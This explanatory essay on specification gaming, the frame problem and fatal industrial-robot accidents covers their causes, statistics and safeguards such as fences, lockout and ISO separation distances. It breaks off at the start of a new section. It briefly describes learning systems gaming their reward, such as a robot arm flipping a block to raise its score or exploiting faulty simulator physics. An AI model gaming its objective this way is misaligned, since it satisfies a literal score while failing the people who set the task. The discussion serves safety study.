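# Specification gaming and the unforeseen consequences of complex code: why programmers miss harmful interactions

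## Doing a task as specified and foreseeing its effects

A machine works from a description of its task that leaves a great deal out. The omissions are usually harmless, but occasionally a machine follows the description exactly and injures someone, wrecks equipment or produces a result nobody wanted. People then ask why the programmer did not foresee it. Safety engineers encounter such cases in factories and control software, and artificial intelligence researchers encounter them in systems that learn by trial and error to raise a score. The researchers call one type specification gaming. A simple machine can show what all these cases have in common.

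Suppose an engineer programs a robot arm to move a metal part from point A to point B. The program is a short list: go to A, close the gripper, lift, travel to B at a set speed, lower, open the gripper. If something goes wrong, an investigator can ask three separate questions. Did the arm follow the program? Did the program describe what the engineer wanted? Did anyone consider what else the movement would do?

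The answers can easily differ. A worn position sensor may leave the arm five centimetres short of B, in which case the arm did not follow its program. Or the arm may follow its program and reach B, but set the part down on the wrong face because the engineer entered a position and forgot the orientation. In that case, the program described the job poorly. Or the part may arrive at B upright and on time, but on the way the arm swings through a gap where a colleague has reached in to free a stuck part. That program correctly described what should happen to the part, but nobody had thought about the gap.

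The engineer surely wanted nobody hurt, but the program did not include that requirement, so the injured colleague and the badly placed part both result from the same kind of omission. That similarity does not explain how the omission came about. An engineer who never pictured a person in the gap made a different mistake from one who pictured the person and decided that a guard cost too much, even though their programs would be identical. Much of the later argument over whether complexity or neglect causes such accidents depends on which kind of engineer wrote the program.

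### Terms

A *specification* states explicitly what a machine should do. It can be a program, a list of requirements, or a score to maximise. The *intended outcome* is what the specification's writers wanted, including what they didn't write down, such as that a robot arm should leave bystanders alone. A *side effect* is a change the machine causes that its specification neither requires nor forbids. Most side effects are trivial, such as the arm warming the air around it or wearing out its bearings.

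Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, discuss a similar problem using a robot that moves a mug. The "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to arrive within a certain time without the mug or any other object breaking. The "design specification" is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep a certain distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The "revealed specification" is what the robot does in use. In this formula, keeping a distance stands in for not breaking anything. That is a reasonable substitute, but a robot could keep its distance throughout and still drag the tablecloth off the table.

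A *hazard* is a state of the system that, together with certain outside conditions, leads to harm. An arm travelling at full speed while the gate of its enclosure stands open is a hazard even if the aisle is empty. The term is useful because it refers to what a designer can control. She can do something about the gate and the speed, but very little about who walks past. A *harmful interaction* is harm that arises from a combination of parts, people or conditions, none of which would cause it alone. The injury in the gap needs all three of the moving arm, the stuck part and the colleague's reach.

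The standard definition of specification gaming comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which describes it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block over. Taken literally, the definition would also cover the injured colleague, but researchers mostly use the term for cases like the block, where the score is high but the task is not done. A learning algorithm is much more likely than a fixed program to end up in a gap in its specification that raises its score, because it tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well. A fixed program reaches a gap only if its path happens to cross one. Krakovna and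 colleagues attribute the result to the task description, not to a flaw in the algorithm.

### Coding errors and specification errors

Suppose the written requirements set the arm's speed at 250 millimetres per second and the programmer types 2,500. That is a coding error, because the program departs from the specification. If the requirements themselves set the speed at 2,500, the programmer enters that number, and the arm breaks someone's wrist, that is a specification error, because the program does what was specified.

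The two need different kinds of checking. Anyone who compares the program with the requirements can find the extra zero, but that comparison won't reveal the dangerous speed, because the program matches the requirements. To catch it, somebody has to compare the requirements with the intended outcome, much of which exists only in people's heads.

In practice, the border depends on what one counts as the specification. Faulty physics in a simulator may let a simulated robot learn to slide along the ground by hooking its legs together. A software engineer would call that a bug. Krakovna and colleagues, who count the training environment as part of the task specification, treat it as a misspecified task, because the researchers training the robot wrongly assumed that the simulator's physics was sound. Krakovna and colleagues expect the same problem outside simulators, for instance when the designers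 of a traffic-routing system assume that the road infrastructure has no software vulnerabilities.

### Four steps of forethought

To prevent a harm by forethought, someone has to think of the effect, know the conditions in which it occurs, recognise it as harmful, and write a rule that prevents it. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

The engineer may never think of the effect. She plans the route as a line from A to B and does not picture the arm's elbow, which swings out behind the gripper and moves through a different space. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that most false assumptions in task descriptions are "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

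She may think of the elbow but be wrong about when people are near it. Nobody stands in the gap during production, so she concludes that nobody stands there while the arm has power. She has never seen the night shift clear a jam, which they do by standing in the gap with the power on.

Or she may know about the night shift but fail to recognise the harm. Even a slow push from the arm would crush the worker against the steel post behind them. She overlooks the post and assumes the arm would leave a bruise at worst, because it moves slowly at that point in its cycle.

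That leaves the rule, which she writes so that the arm stops whenever the gate opens. But a worker can lean in over the conveyor without opening the gate. The rule can also create a new hazard if a sudden stop shakes a heavy part out of the gripper.

Only writing the rule is programming in the ordinary sense. The earlier steps require knowing the arm's geometry, how people on the shop floor really work, and what a human body can withstand, and an excellent programmer may know none of this. Rudner and Toner describe difficulties at both ends of the sequence for systems that learn. Designers struggle to express complex environments and objectives in simple equations, which makes the rule hard to write. The systems also encounter situations that no designer foresaw, a problem that arises much earlier in the sequence.

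### Does a machine do only what it is told?

Long before there were robots to program, people argued over a claim that might seem to settle all this: if a machine does only what it is told, then every harm it causes is already in its instructions, and a careful enough reader could find it.

In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G, which the website Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wanted to counter exaggerated ideas of its powers. Note F, which is quoted less often, implies that the person who gives the orders need not know what they will produce. Lovelace wrote there that the engine could solve a formula nobody had yet worked out,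 as long as the series of operations was known. Her example was the motion of the moon, for which several astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients and agreed exactly on only 101. She added that one could even invent laws for series arbitrarily and obtain numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she doubted that this would be much more than "philosophical amusement".

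In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to "Lady Lovelace's objection" by saying that machines did surprise him. The essay *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* calls this a peculiar translation of her point. It is peculiar, because she was writing about what the engine can originate, whereas surprise depends on what the observer expected. But Turing's version is more useful for studying foresight, since a programmer who fails to expect an injury has failed whether or not the machine originated anything. Turing returned to the objection when he discussed machines that learn. He wrote that one could picture a machine as a piano string, which responds when the hammer strikes and then falls quiet. He also asked whether some machine might resemble an atomic pile above its critical size, in which a single neutron from outside sets off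 a growing disturbance.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, and that people can therefore always correct the machines they make. He granted that people may well be able, in principle, to understand sooner or later how any machine they build behaves. But a machine that works much faster than its operators can finish the job before anyone understands what it is doing, just as a car with working brakes can still hit a wall if the driver sees it too late. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere in time, they had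 better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who had written a well-known checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In the abridged version in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will, and that, except for rare malfunctions, it outputs nothing that has not been put in. He argues that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel still objected to Wiener's 1960 article in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a later set of comments, where he contrasted it with another Wiener paper that he praised as level-headed.

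Samuel's own program shows how both men could be right. A program can follow its instructions exactly and still surprise its author, who knows the instructions but not everything that follows from them. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights with experience. In the *IBM Journal* of July 1959, he reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of machine time to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program. He had supplied the rules of the game, a list of features that might matter and the procedure for changing the weights, so in his sense nothing came out that he had not put in. But he could not have predicted the program's moves, or he would have played as well as it did. He could not have found them by searching every possible path through a game either, since by his estimate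 that would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three choices per billionth of a second.

The same article contains a case that fits Wiener's warning well. One term in the scoring formula measured the advantage in pieces, and the experimenter had to set its sign by hand. Samuel noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away. Samuel could say that such a machine was doing what its programmer told it to do, and Wiener could say of the same run that the programmer had put the wrong purpose into it. The reversed sign would be a coding error if the programmer had mistyped it, and a specification error if he had misunderstood the game. The learning procedure would correct neither error, because the sign is part of what defines winning for the program.

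Samuel's position establishes where the instructions come from and, plausibly, who is responsible for them. It does not help the person who wrote them work out the consequences before the machine acts.

### The argument from complexity

Samuel could at least read his whole program. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) argue in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, that programmers can no longer do even that. They call it a common misconception that robots will do only what people have programmed them to do, a belief they date to a time when one person could write and understand an entire program.

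They argue that no individual can predict the effect of a given command "with absolute certainty", because teams of programmers now write programs with millions of lines of code, no member of the team knows the entire program, and portions of it may interact in unexpected and untested ways. In terms of the four steps, the difficulty begins with thinking of the effect at all. If a behaviour appears only when two portions run together, a programmer who reads only the portion she wrote will find nothing there to suggest it. Their conclusion is only about certainty, and they do not estimate how often such interactions occur or how many of them hurt anyone.

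Lin and colleagues add that growing complexity may lead to "emergent" behaviours, which nobody programmed and which arise from the complexity itself. Samuel would presumably have answered that these too follow from the instructions, and he could have said so without predicting any of them. Lin and colleagues also note that designers want robots to learn because they cannot anticipate every situation a robot will meet. If designers could predict what a robot would learn, they would program it in directly. Lin and colleagues worry most about robots in unstructured environments, which they contrast with "the carefully-structured domain of a factory".

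## How industrial robots injure people while running as programmed

Conventional industrial robots have killed people since at least 1979, and several of the best-documented deaths can be explained without a programming error. These deaths happened where harm ought to be easiest to foresee. Lin and colleagues distinguish the factory from other settings as a carefully structured place, and a conventional robot there repeats one short cycle in one spot, usually behind a fence, and does not learn.

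### What the controller stores

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the technical manual of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes how most robots are programmed. A trained worker switches the robot to manual mode, uses a portable control box called a teach pendant to move the arm to each position the task requires, and stores each position. In automatic mode, a computer called the controller repeatedly moves the arm through the stored positions, opening and closing the gripper at set points.

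The stored list doesn't include the route between positions, which the controller calculates. In the mode that OSHA calls joint motion, all the joints arrive at the same moment and the tool travels along a curve. A person who teaches the robot two points chooses where the gripper will stop, but not the curve it follows between them.

Robots also have to coordinate with other machines, so their programs contain waits. During a wait, the arm holds its position until a signal arrives, for instance that the press has opened or that a part has reached the end of the conveyor. Many of these signals are either on or off. The signals and the angles of the robot's own joints are nearly all the data a conventional controller has about its surroundings, and none of it represents a person. Somebody walking through the robot's enclosure, or cell, has no effect on the program unless they change a signal,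 perhaps by opening a gate with a switch on it.

A worker may watch a robot arm for a whole shift without seeing everything it does. OSHA warns that robot programs are typically complex, that some movements happen only rarely, and that one program can call up another with different speeds or positions.

### Clearing a jam

Imagine a small cell in which a robot moves castings from a conveyor to a press. Its program has five instructions:

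1. Move to a point above the end of the conveyor.
2. Wait until something breaks the photobeam there.
3. Drop to the conveyor at full speed, close the gripper and lift.
4. Carry the casting to the press, release it and withdraw.
5. Signal the press to close, then return to instruction 1.

One casting comes down the conveyor at an angle and wedges against the side rail, a hand's width short of the beam. The arm stays above the conveyor at instruction 2. The machine looks stopped to a worker, but the motors have power and the program is in the middle of its cycle. The worker squeezes through a gap beside the press, leans over the conveyor and pushes the casting straight. The casting slides forward and breaks the beam, the signal changes, and instruction 3 brings the arm down on the worker's back.

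The robot carried out every instruction correctly and in order, and the photobeam worked. The programmer had used a broken beam to mean both that a casting was ready and that the arm could safely fetch it. In normal production, the arm can safely fetch a casting whenever one is ready. During the jam, the worker's repair caused a casting to break the beam while it was unsafe for the arm to move, and the arm started. It would also have started if the worker's forearm had broken the beam.

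OSHA lists a very similar real accident. A worker from a service company cleaned the reflector of a photobeam while the robot was in automatic mode. This restored the signal, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker. OSHA's list of possible causes includes insufficient safeguarding and a failure to consider lockout, which means cutting the machine's energy supply and physically locking it off.

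Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, describe a driverless forklift that killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling company in 2015. When its sensors detected an object or worker in its path, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm. Investigators believe he heard the alarm and went to remove a piece of plastic that had caught on the forks. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the area the sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed operation and the forks came down on him.

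The manufacturer had foreseen part of this danger, because it required an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstacle, but it relied on the worker to press the stop. The vehicle was programmed to carry on as soon as the obstacle was gone, which is sensible when someone has dragged a pallet aside. Somebody had thought of the effect, but the last of the four steps of forethought, writing a rule to prevent it, failed.

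### Going in to fix something

Robert Williams, a Ford worker in Michigan, was also investigating a malfunction when he was killed in January 1979. He had entered the third level of an automated storage system, where a transfer vehicle, a cart that moved castings to and from the shelves, hit him from behind and crushed him. The robot kept working, and half an hour passed before anyone found his body. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counts a 1979 death at a car plant, evidently this one, as the first robot-related death in the country.

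The Williams case, often cited as the first in which a robot killed someone, is a doubtful example of a robot doing so while running as programmed. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1987), placed the malfunction in the storage system. Levin (1989), writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.*, called the machine that struck Williams "malfunctioning". By some accounts the system had been giving wrong inventory readings, so Williams had to fetch parts by hand. If that was the only fault, the cart that struck him may well have been working correctly. Neither court had to decide whether it was.

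Williams's widow sued Litton, which had designed and built the system. A jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of implied warranty and awarded $10 million. Litton later settled for less, without admitting negligence or accepting that the verdict was proper. It then sought the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had failed to send Williams to Litton's training programmes and had let him into the system while the lockout was off. Levin held that a company accused of its own active fault could not recover from the worker's employer without an express contract, so Litton's claim failed without any court establishing whether its allegations were true.

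Four early deaths in Japan have more in common with the jam. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, summarise them from an earlier publication. In one, a repairman climbed over a safety fence while a robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. Sanderson and colleagues don't name him, but the description fits Kenji Urada, who died in 1981. In another, a worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, and the robot squeezed him to death.

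In the other two Japanese cases, a person restarted the robot. One man stepped between a robot and an industrial planer, switched the robot back on before he was clear of it, and died when it crushed him against the planer. In the second case, somebody started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach. A start command has the same effect whether the cell is empty or occupied. OSHA describes a similar but less serious accident: a worker accidentally tripped the power switch of an assembly robot, and the arm hit the hand of the person servicing it. OSHA adds that turning on the power should never by itself make a robot move.

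### The back of the arm

The fatal accident that investigators have described most fully happened on 21 July 1984 at an American die-casting company with about 280 employees. The company was experienced in die-casting but new to robots, having put two into production during the previous two years. The victim was 34 and had 15 years' experience. He had finished the robot manufacturer's one-week course three weeks earlier, and his colleagues thought him among the best at working with the machines. A team from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US federal agency for workplace safety research, visited about a month after the accident, and Sanderson and colleagues reported its findings.

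The robot took each casting out of the die-casting machine, dipped it into a tank to cool and put it into a trimming press. This cycle had 27 steps and lasted about a minute. Two horizontal rails and a gate separated the robot from the rest of the shop, and an interlock switch would stop the robot if the gate opened. But the fence had a 32-inch (81 cm) gap between the gate and the die-casting machine, and a 19-inch (48 cm) gap at the far end of the rails. The operator went in through one of those gaps, or over or through the rails. He had an air hose with him, so his colleagues thought he was probably blowing scrap metal off the floor.

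While he was inside, the rear end of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel post. NIOSH's December 1984 alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, suggests that he had assumed this area was safe because it was outside the arm's working zone. This was a real instance of the hazard in the previous section's imaginary example of the engineer, the elbow and the post. According to Sanderson and colleagues, neither the victim nor the management had noticed the hazard.

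The company had installed the post as a safety device to limit the arm if the robot lost control and moved erratically. But the post stood within reach of the robot's back end, which created a pinch point even when the robot was working perfectly.

The man's body stalled the robot, but the arm kept pressing on his chest because the controller was still driving it along its programmed path. A controller of this kind compares the arm's actual position with its programmed position and drives the arm to close the gap. A chest in the way affects that calculation just as a heavy load or a stiff joint would. The operator at the next machine heard the air hose hissing steadily for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Co-workers tried several times to free the man with the teach pendant and failed. The director of manufacturing finally freed him with a pendant from another robot, but he died five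 days later.

Sanderson and colleagues thought the main factor may have been the victim's own behaviour, since both the course and his coworkers had warned him against going in. OSHA describes what appears to be the same accident and lists inadequate guarding and a badly placed post as possible causes. Either way, the robot did what its program required. The company replaced its rails with a fence that covered the gaps. Sanderson and colleagues suggested software that would reverse the arm when it met an obstruction, and noted that one American manufacturer had already developed such a system.

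Sanderson and colleagues compared this death with the four in Japan and found that all five victims had experience and training, went in to fix what they saw as a problem, and bypassed a safety measure. A robot struck each of them from behind and pushed or crushed them against other equipment. These cases are evidence against the idea that such deaths happen mainly to people who don't understand the machine. However, five cases can't establish how common the pattern is, and earlier reports may well have favoured dramatic accidents.

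### When the neighbouring robot moves

A worker may also take proper care with one robot and overlook another. OSHA notes that the spaces two robots can reach may overlap, so one can hit a person working on the other. This can happen even when each program is correct for its own cell, because the overlap appears in neither program and the worker may have stopped only one of the robots.

A lawsuit described a similar incident at a car-parts plant in Michigan, where Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died in 2015. Her husband alleged that a robot had entered the section where she was working from a neighbouring section that it should never have left.

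### Counting the deaths and injuries

These cases became known because someone investigated or sued, so they can't show what usually happens. To get a broader picture, Layne, a NIOSH researcher, used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news reports and other documents. The census had no separate code for robots, so he searched the written descriptions of deaths from 1992 to 2017 for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton". He then read the results and kept only the deaths in which he could confirm that a robot was involved.

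That left 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 of them involving stationary robots. In 32 of the 41, the robot made direct contact with the victim while moving under its own power. In 24, someone was doing maintenance on the robot at the time, so at least 15 deaths must belong to both groups. The descriptions included the maintenance task in 17 cases, and in 12 of those it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

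Some of the 32 deaths in which a robot moved under its own power may have involved a fault, such as a bad position sensor, rather than a robot running as programmed. The figure for maintenance is more likely to be too low than too high. Descriptions mentioned maintenance in 8 of 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of 22 after that, but the later descriptions were also more detailed, so Layne treats such figures as lower bounds. He also suspects that his search missed some deaths because it did not include words such as "manipulator".

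NIOSH had earlier published a higher number for a shorter period. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reported 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, and ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017) confirms that the number came from the same census. Layne does not mention the earlier number. The most likely explanation is that it used a broader definition of a robot or a looser test of whether one was involved. The census text can contain the word "robot" when no robot was involved, and Layne rejected some cases in which the word only described the victim's regular duties. A search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* also returns an entry titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". This explanation is still a guess, because checking it would require comparing the two lists of cases.

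In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) identified 77 robot-related accidents, mostly nonfatal, in OSHA's Severe Injury Reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues analysed the task in progress, the event that set off each accident and the contributing factors. They concluded that workplaces need guards, as well as collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs and not just whole bodies. A sensor that reliably detects a person walking in may miss a hand. They also asked for more structured and detailed reports, which suggests that the existing ones provide limited evidence about causes.

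In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found many more cases by including minor injuries. Of their 1,076 claims, 85% involved only medical treatment or at most a week off work. About a fifth of the claims arose from overexertion and similar strain, such as lifting parts while loading a machine, and about a tenth from falls, slips and trips. The robot had no power in at least 202 cases. So a large share of "robot-related" injuries have little to do with the robot's program.

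Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have contributed. That is plausible, but they could not calculate claim rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the firms. Having fewer people work near robots would also have reduced claims.

### The missing denominator

Neither Layne nor Sanders and colleagues measured exposure, meaning how many people worked near robots, for how long and doing what. Their counts therefore can't show whether robots have become safer or more dangerous. The number of deaths in Layne's census data stayed between seven and nine in each period of about five years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. These figures don't establish that the risk per robot fell, because the deaths counted were all in the United States and Layne's search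 missed an unknown number of others.

The same gap limits the finding about maintenance. Suppose the 17 deaths with no mention of maintenance all happened during other work. If maintenance took up a tenth of the hours people spent near robots, an hour of it was about 13 times as deadly as an hour of other work. If it took up half the hours, the ratio was only 1.4. The death counts fit both ratios, though most people in the industry would probably expect something nearer the first.

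Among 36 Swedish robot accidents that Sanderson and colleagues mention, 14 happened during normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setup. OSHA cites studies in Sweden and Japan for the view that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, but these older figures suggest some caution. Sanderson and colleagues also quote one of the few accident rates available, one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977, but it doesn't account for the hours people spent beside the robots.

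These counts also omit the injuries that robots prevented by taking over dangerous jobs. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study which found that exposure to robots reduced disability by 5%. A complete account would weigh such gains against the crushings and amputations.

### Fences, interlocks and lockout

To prevent the accident in the imaginary cell through better programming, the programmer would have had to foresee a particular jam and a person reaching in at a particular moment. Someone building a fence needs to know how far the robot can reach, including its back end and whatever it carries, but can ignore the order of its movements. If the factory changes the program, the fence will still keep people away from the arm as long as the robot's reach stays the same.

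People sometimes need to enter, so the fence has a gate with an interlock. In 1984, NIOSH recommended such gates, with motion sensors, light curtains (rows of beams that stop the machine when interrupted) or floor sensors as a backup in case somebody crossed the barrier elsewhere. At the die-casting company, only the gate was protected, so the operator could get in another way without stopping the robot. NIOSH also recommended barriers to keep people out of the space between a robot and any nearby post.

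Lockout goes further, because the worker cuts off the machine's energy and locks the switch in the off position so that no sensor signal, program or colleague can start it. The worker also has to deal with stored energy. OSHA mentions capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders, and warns that an arm can drop on someone if a hydraulic line loses pressure. Once the power is off and the stored energy is released, the worker's safety no longer depends on whether the beam is clear or which instruction comes next. Layne concludes that guarded areas, combined with complete shutdown and lockout during non-routine work, are the most effective way to prevent accidents with traditional industrial robots.

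All three measures rely on a single prediction that people will stay outside, or will shut the machine down before they go in, rather than on many predictions about the arm's movements. That prediction fails most often during non-routine work, such as clearing jams, cleaning, repair and programming.

### Why non-routine work defeats the guards

A fence protects people during production because nobody needs to be inside, but a worker has to enter to free a stuck casting, and the job often seems too small to justify the full lockout procedure. If a jam takes twenty seconds to clear and lockout takes five minutes, a worker who follows the rule ten times in a shift loses most of an hour of production. One who slips through a gap in the fence instead loses a few minutes and usually comes to no harm. OSHA lists time pressure, which sometimes comes from the workers themselves, among the sources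 of hazards, and calls overfamiliarity with the machine the most common problem.

Some tasks also require power, because a technician has to move the robot to teach it a position and may have to watch an intermittent fault as it happens. For such work OSHA requires manual mode, in which no part of the robot should move faster than 250 millimetres per second. The person inside holds an enabling device, usually a three-position switch on the teach pendant. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard, since a frightened person may do either.

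These rules restore only some of the protection that the worker lost by passing the fence. OSHA warns that some safeguards may be inactive in manual mode. A low speed gives people time to step aside, but it helps much less when a post is behind them. An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second still closes a half-metre gap in two seconds. Slow movement also doesn't prevent sustained pressure, which caused the die-casting death.

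OSHA says that the people who design safeguards also find it hard to list all the maintenance and troubleshooting tasks, because these vary so widely. Its example of a risk assessment includes changing a lamp above the robot, a job unrelated to the robot that still puts someone within its reach. Someone who looked for hazards by starting from the program would miss this one.

NIOSH recommended remote diagnostic equipment so that workers could do as much troubleshooting as possible from outside the robot's work area. When someone did have to enter, it recommended having a second worker standing by who could turn off the robot.

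### Keeping a measured distance

Many newer installations have no complete fence because people and robots share the space. OSHA describes several ways to protect people there. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to injure them. The permitted force depends on the part of the body and on whether the person can move away or is trapped against something. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors detect anyone who approaches, and the robot slows down or stops before they can reach it.

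For this second method, somebody has to work out how far away the robot must begin to stop. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, gives a formula for the minimum distance. In simplified notation it is:

*S* = (*v* × *T*) + *R* + *B* + *C* + *Z*

Here *v* is the person's approach speed, and *T* is the time the system needs to react and stop the robot. *R* is how far the robot travels while the system reacts, and *B* is how far it travels while braking. *C* is the distance a part of the body, such as an outstretched arm, can intrude before the sensor detects it. *Z* allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

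Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds, which makes *T* half a second. In that time the person covers 0.8 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres during the reaction and 0.2 metres while braking. With an intrusion allowance of 0.2 metres and 0.1 metres for measurement error, the sum is:

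1.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.4 metres

More than half of that distance comes from the person's walking, so a slow stop adds a lot to it even if the robot hardly moves. If the system took a full second to react and stop, the person would walk 1.6 metres in that time, and the total would rise to at least 2.2 metres.

Like a fence, the formula removes the need to predict what the robot will be doing when someone arrives. But it works only if the sensor detects the person and the person approaches no faster than assumed. The driverless forklift in the bottling plant had already stopped, and its sensors could not detect a man kneeling under the forks. The conditions for restarting therefore matter as much as the distance allowed for stopping. OSHA accepts an automatic restart only if the system can confirm that nobody remains in the protected space, which requires sensors that keep detecting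 people after they stop moving.

When ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025, it incorporated the rules for shared workspaces. The revision also made the requirements for safety functions more explicit, introduced classes of robots with corresponding tests, and added guidance on grippers and other tools and on stations where people load parts by hand. It added cybersecurity requirements because someone who gains access to a controller could raise a speed limit or shrink a protected zone. OSHA's manual, which predates the revision, already advised employers to check whether anyone had changed a robot's safety settings since the last inspection by comparing their checksums, which are short codes calculated from the stored values.

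## What a specification leaves out

If a robot arm is behind a fence, its programmer does not have to list the ways it could hurt someone. A household robot, a driverless car or a program that edits files cannot be fenced off, because it has to work among the things it could damage. Somebody must either describe what it should leave alone or give it a way to work that out. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) met this difficulty in the 1960s when they tried the seemingly much easier task of describing in logic what happens when a person does one simple thing.

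### What stays the same and what has to be true

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program to derive plans from written facts. One of their examples was looking up a phone number and dialing it. They had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. People would assume this without being told, but the program could not infer it from the other facts. If a description covers *n* actions and *m* facts that could change, it might need *m* × *n* statements of this kind. For 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that makes 100,000, nearly all of them stating that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes called this the *frame problem*.

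Planning programs soon avoided most of that writing by assuming that anything an action's description doesn't mention stays as it was. STRIPS, a planner from the early 1970s, worked this way. The rule saves a lot of work, but it also means that an omission can lead the program to a false conclusion. If nobody wrote that pulling a wagon moves whatever is on it, the program will conclude that the load stays behind.

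McCarthy later named a related difficulty, the *qualification problem*, which concerns the conditions an action needs to work. To cross a river in a rowing boat, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. The boat must not leak or be chained to the bank, and it is easy to think of more conditions.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes two everyday cases of incomplete specifications. Driverless cars in Boston had a rule against running into obstacles, so they stopped for seagulls that wouldn't move out of the street. Stopping works only if the obstacle eventually moves, and nobody had written down that condition. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman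 who was asleep on the floor. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, this problem came to light only after people in Asia began using the machines. Presumably the designers hadn't pictured anyone sleeping on the floor.

A program that plans with an inaccurate model of the world will usually fail at its task eventually, and then somebody corrects the model. Side effects are harder to discover because the program may still complete its task. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a driverless car that takes the quickest route through a row of puddles and soaks the people on the pavement. The passenger arrives on time, and nothing in the car's measurements shows a problem. Even a machine that detects a change may have no information that the change is bad. For example, a robot's camera can register a scratch on a wall even if nothing in the robot's program marks scratches as unwelcome.

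### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the frame problem with a story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room where a time bomb is about to go off. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 had the information that the bomb was on the wagon, but had not inferred that moving the wagon would bring the bomb along.

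The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while it is still working out how many times the wheels will turn. So the designers build R2D1, which sorts relevant implications from irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring the thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

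R1 resembles the engineer who never thinks of the robot's elbow. Dennett's R1D1 and R2D1 show why such an engineer can't solve the problem by considering every consequence. The list of consequences is endless, and inspecting each one before discarding it adds to the work. Designers have months rather than the minutes R2D1 had, but they face the same endless list.

The story is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often real machines or designers fail in this way. People would rarely make the mistake of wheeling the bomb out with the wagon, and they don't need to prove irrelevant facts about the walls to avoid it. A present-day language model, asked about the wagon, would very likely mention the bomb, which weakens the story as an account of what machines can know. But a system that can state a danger when asked may still fail to take it into account in the middle of a task, and tests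 of software agents suggest that this happens often.

### When an omission becomes costly

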